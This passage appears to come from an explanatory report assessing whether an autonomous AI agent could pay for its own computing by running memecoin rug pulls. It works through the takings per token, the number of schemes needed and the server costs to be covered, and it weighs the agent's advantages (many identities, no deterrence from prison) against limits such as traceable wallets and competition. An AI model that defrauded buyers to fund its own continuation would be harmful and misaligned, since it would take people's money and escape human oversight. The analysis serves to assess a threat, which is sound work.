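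An agent can also earn money without making much profit. In a 2025 simulation by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, agents searched 2,849 recent smart contracts for weaknesses and found two new ones, worth $3,694. Running one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, which left barely any profit. Running costs have tended to fall as models improve, however.

### How many schemes it would take

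Chen and colleagues traced $151 million to 76,469 tokens, an average of about $1,975 each. At that rate, making $1 million would take about 500 tokens, and making $100 million would take about 50,600, two-thirds of all the rug pulls in the study. The $151 million total is uncertain because some of the money may have been counted twice. The table shows how much the number of tokens needed depends on the assumption used.

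| Takings per token | Where the figure comes from | Tokens for $1 million | Tokens for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,975 | the published total | about 510 | about 50,600 |
| $1,050 | a total of $80 million, if most records are duplicates | about 960 | about 95,600 |
| $960 | the 78 largest groups combined | about 1,040 | about 104,000 |
| $100 | the median large group | 10,000 | 1 million |

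A few large wins raise the average earnings per token, so most operators who launch hundreds of tokens would earn less than that average, and a few would earn far more. For example, one address received $10.6 million. If all of it came from a single token, which the study does not establish, an operator who launched 500 of the 76,469 tokens would have had less than a 1% chance of having launched that one.

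Another problem with the $100 million calculation is that the extra tokens would compete for the same buyers. If an agent added 50,600 typical tokens to the 76,469 and buyers' total losses stayed at $151 million, the average per token would fall to about $1,190, and the agent would collect $60 million instead of $100 million. Adding 500 tokens would hardly change the average. Today's average is probably also lower than in early 2025, since Pump.fun's revenue per launch seems to have fallen.

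An agent could cover its costs with much less than $1 million. If it rented a server for $20 an hour, it would need about $175,000 a year. That would take about 89 successful schemes a year at $1,975 per token, or about 1,750 at $100 per token, which is roughly five a day. Launching that many is feasible, since people and their software are launching more than 50,000 tokens a day on Pump.fun alone. It would be harder to find buyers for five tokens every day who lose enough to leave the agent $500 after it pays for promotion and for all the tokens that fail.

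### Advantages and limits of an autonomous operator

The main advantage of an agent would be that it could replace the person who writes the posts, answers buyers and changes the plan when it stops working. One operator, whether a person or the agent itself, could then run many more promotions at once. Agents can also use thousands of identities and work at all hours, but scripts gave human operators most of that advantage years ago.

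The threat of prison cannot deter software, although a person who sets an agent to commit fraud remains liable for it. This lack of deterrence matters less for small rug pulls, because the people who launch them are unlikely to go to prison anyway. Prosecutors have brought very few cases compared with the number of suspect tokens. It would matter more in a large fraud, where a person runs a serious risk of arrest, but large frauds have usually depended on a president, a celebrity or some other source of publicity that an unknown agent lacks.

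An operator that launches many tokens also leaves more evidence, because each launch gives analysts another chance to link its wallets. Copies of one model that run similar schemes may also write and trade in similar ways. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers could then block a whole network's money at once, but they could not block SOL that stayed in the agent's own wallets.

Competition is probably the most important limit. If one agent could fund itself with memecoins, other people could soon run the same model for the same purpose, and the agent's own copies would also compete with it. All of them would sell to a few million wallets, many of which belong to traders' bots. Earnings per token would fall until the least successful operators could no longer pay for their computing.

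A capable agent could plausibly cover modest running costs from such schemes, at least for a while, although none is known to have done so. Making $1 million would probably take a rare success or at least a year of steady work without a serious error. An agent is very unlikely to make $100 million through repetition alone, because it would have to take most of the money that buyers currently lose to all other operators.
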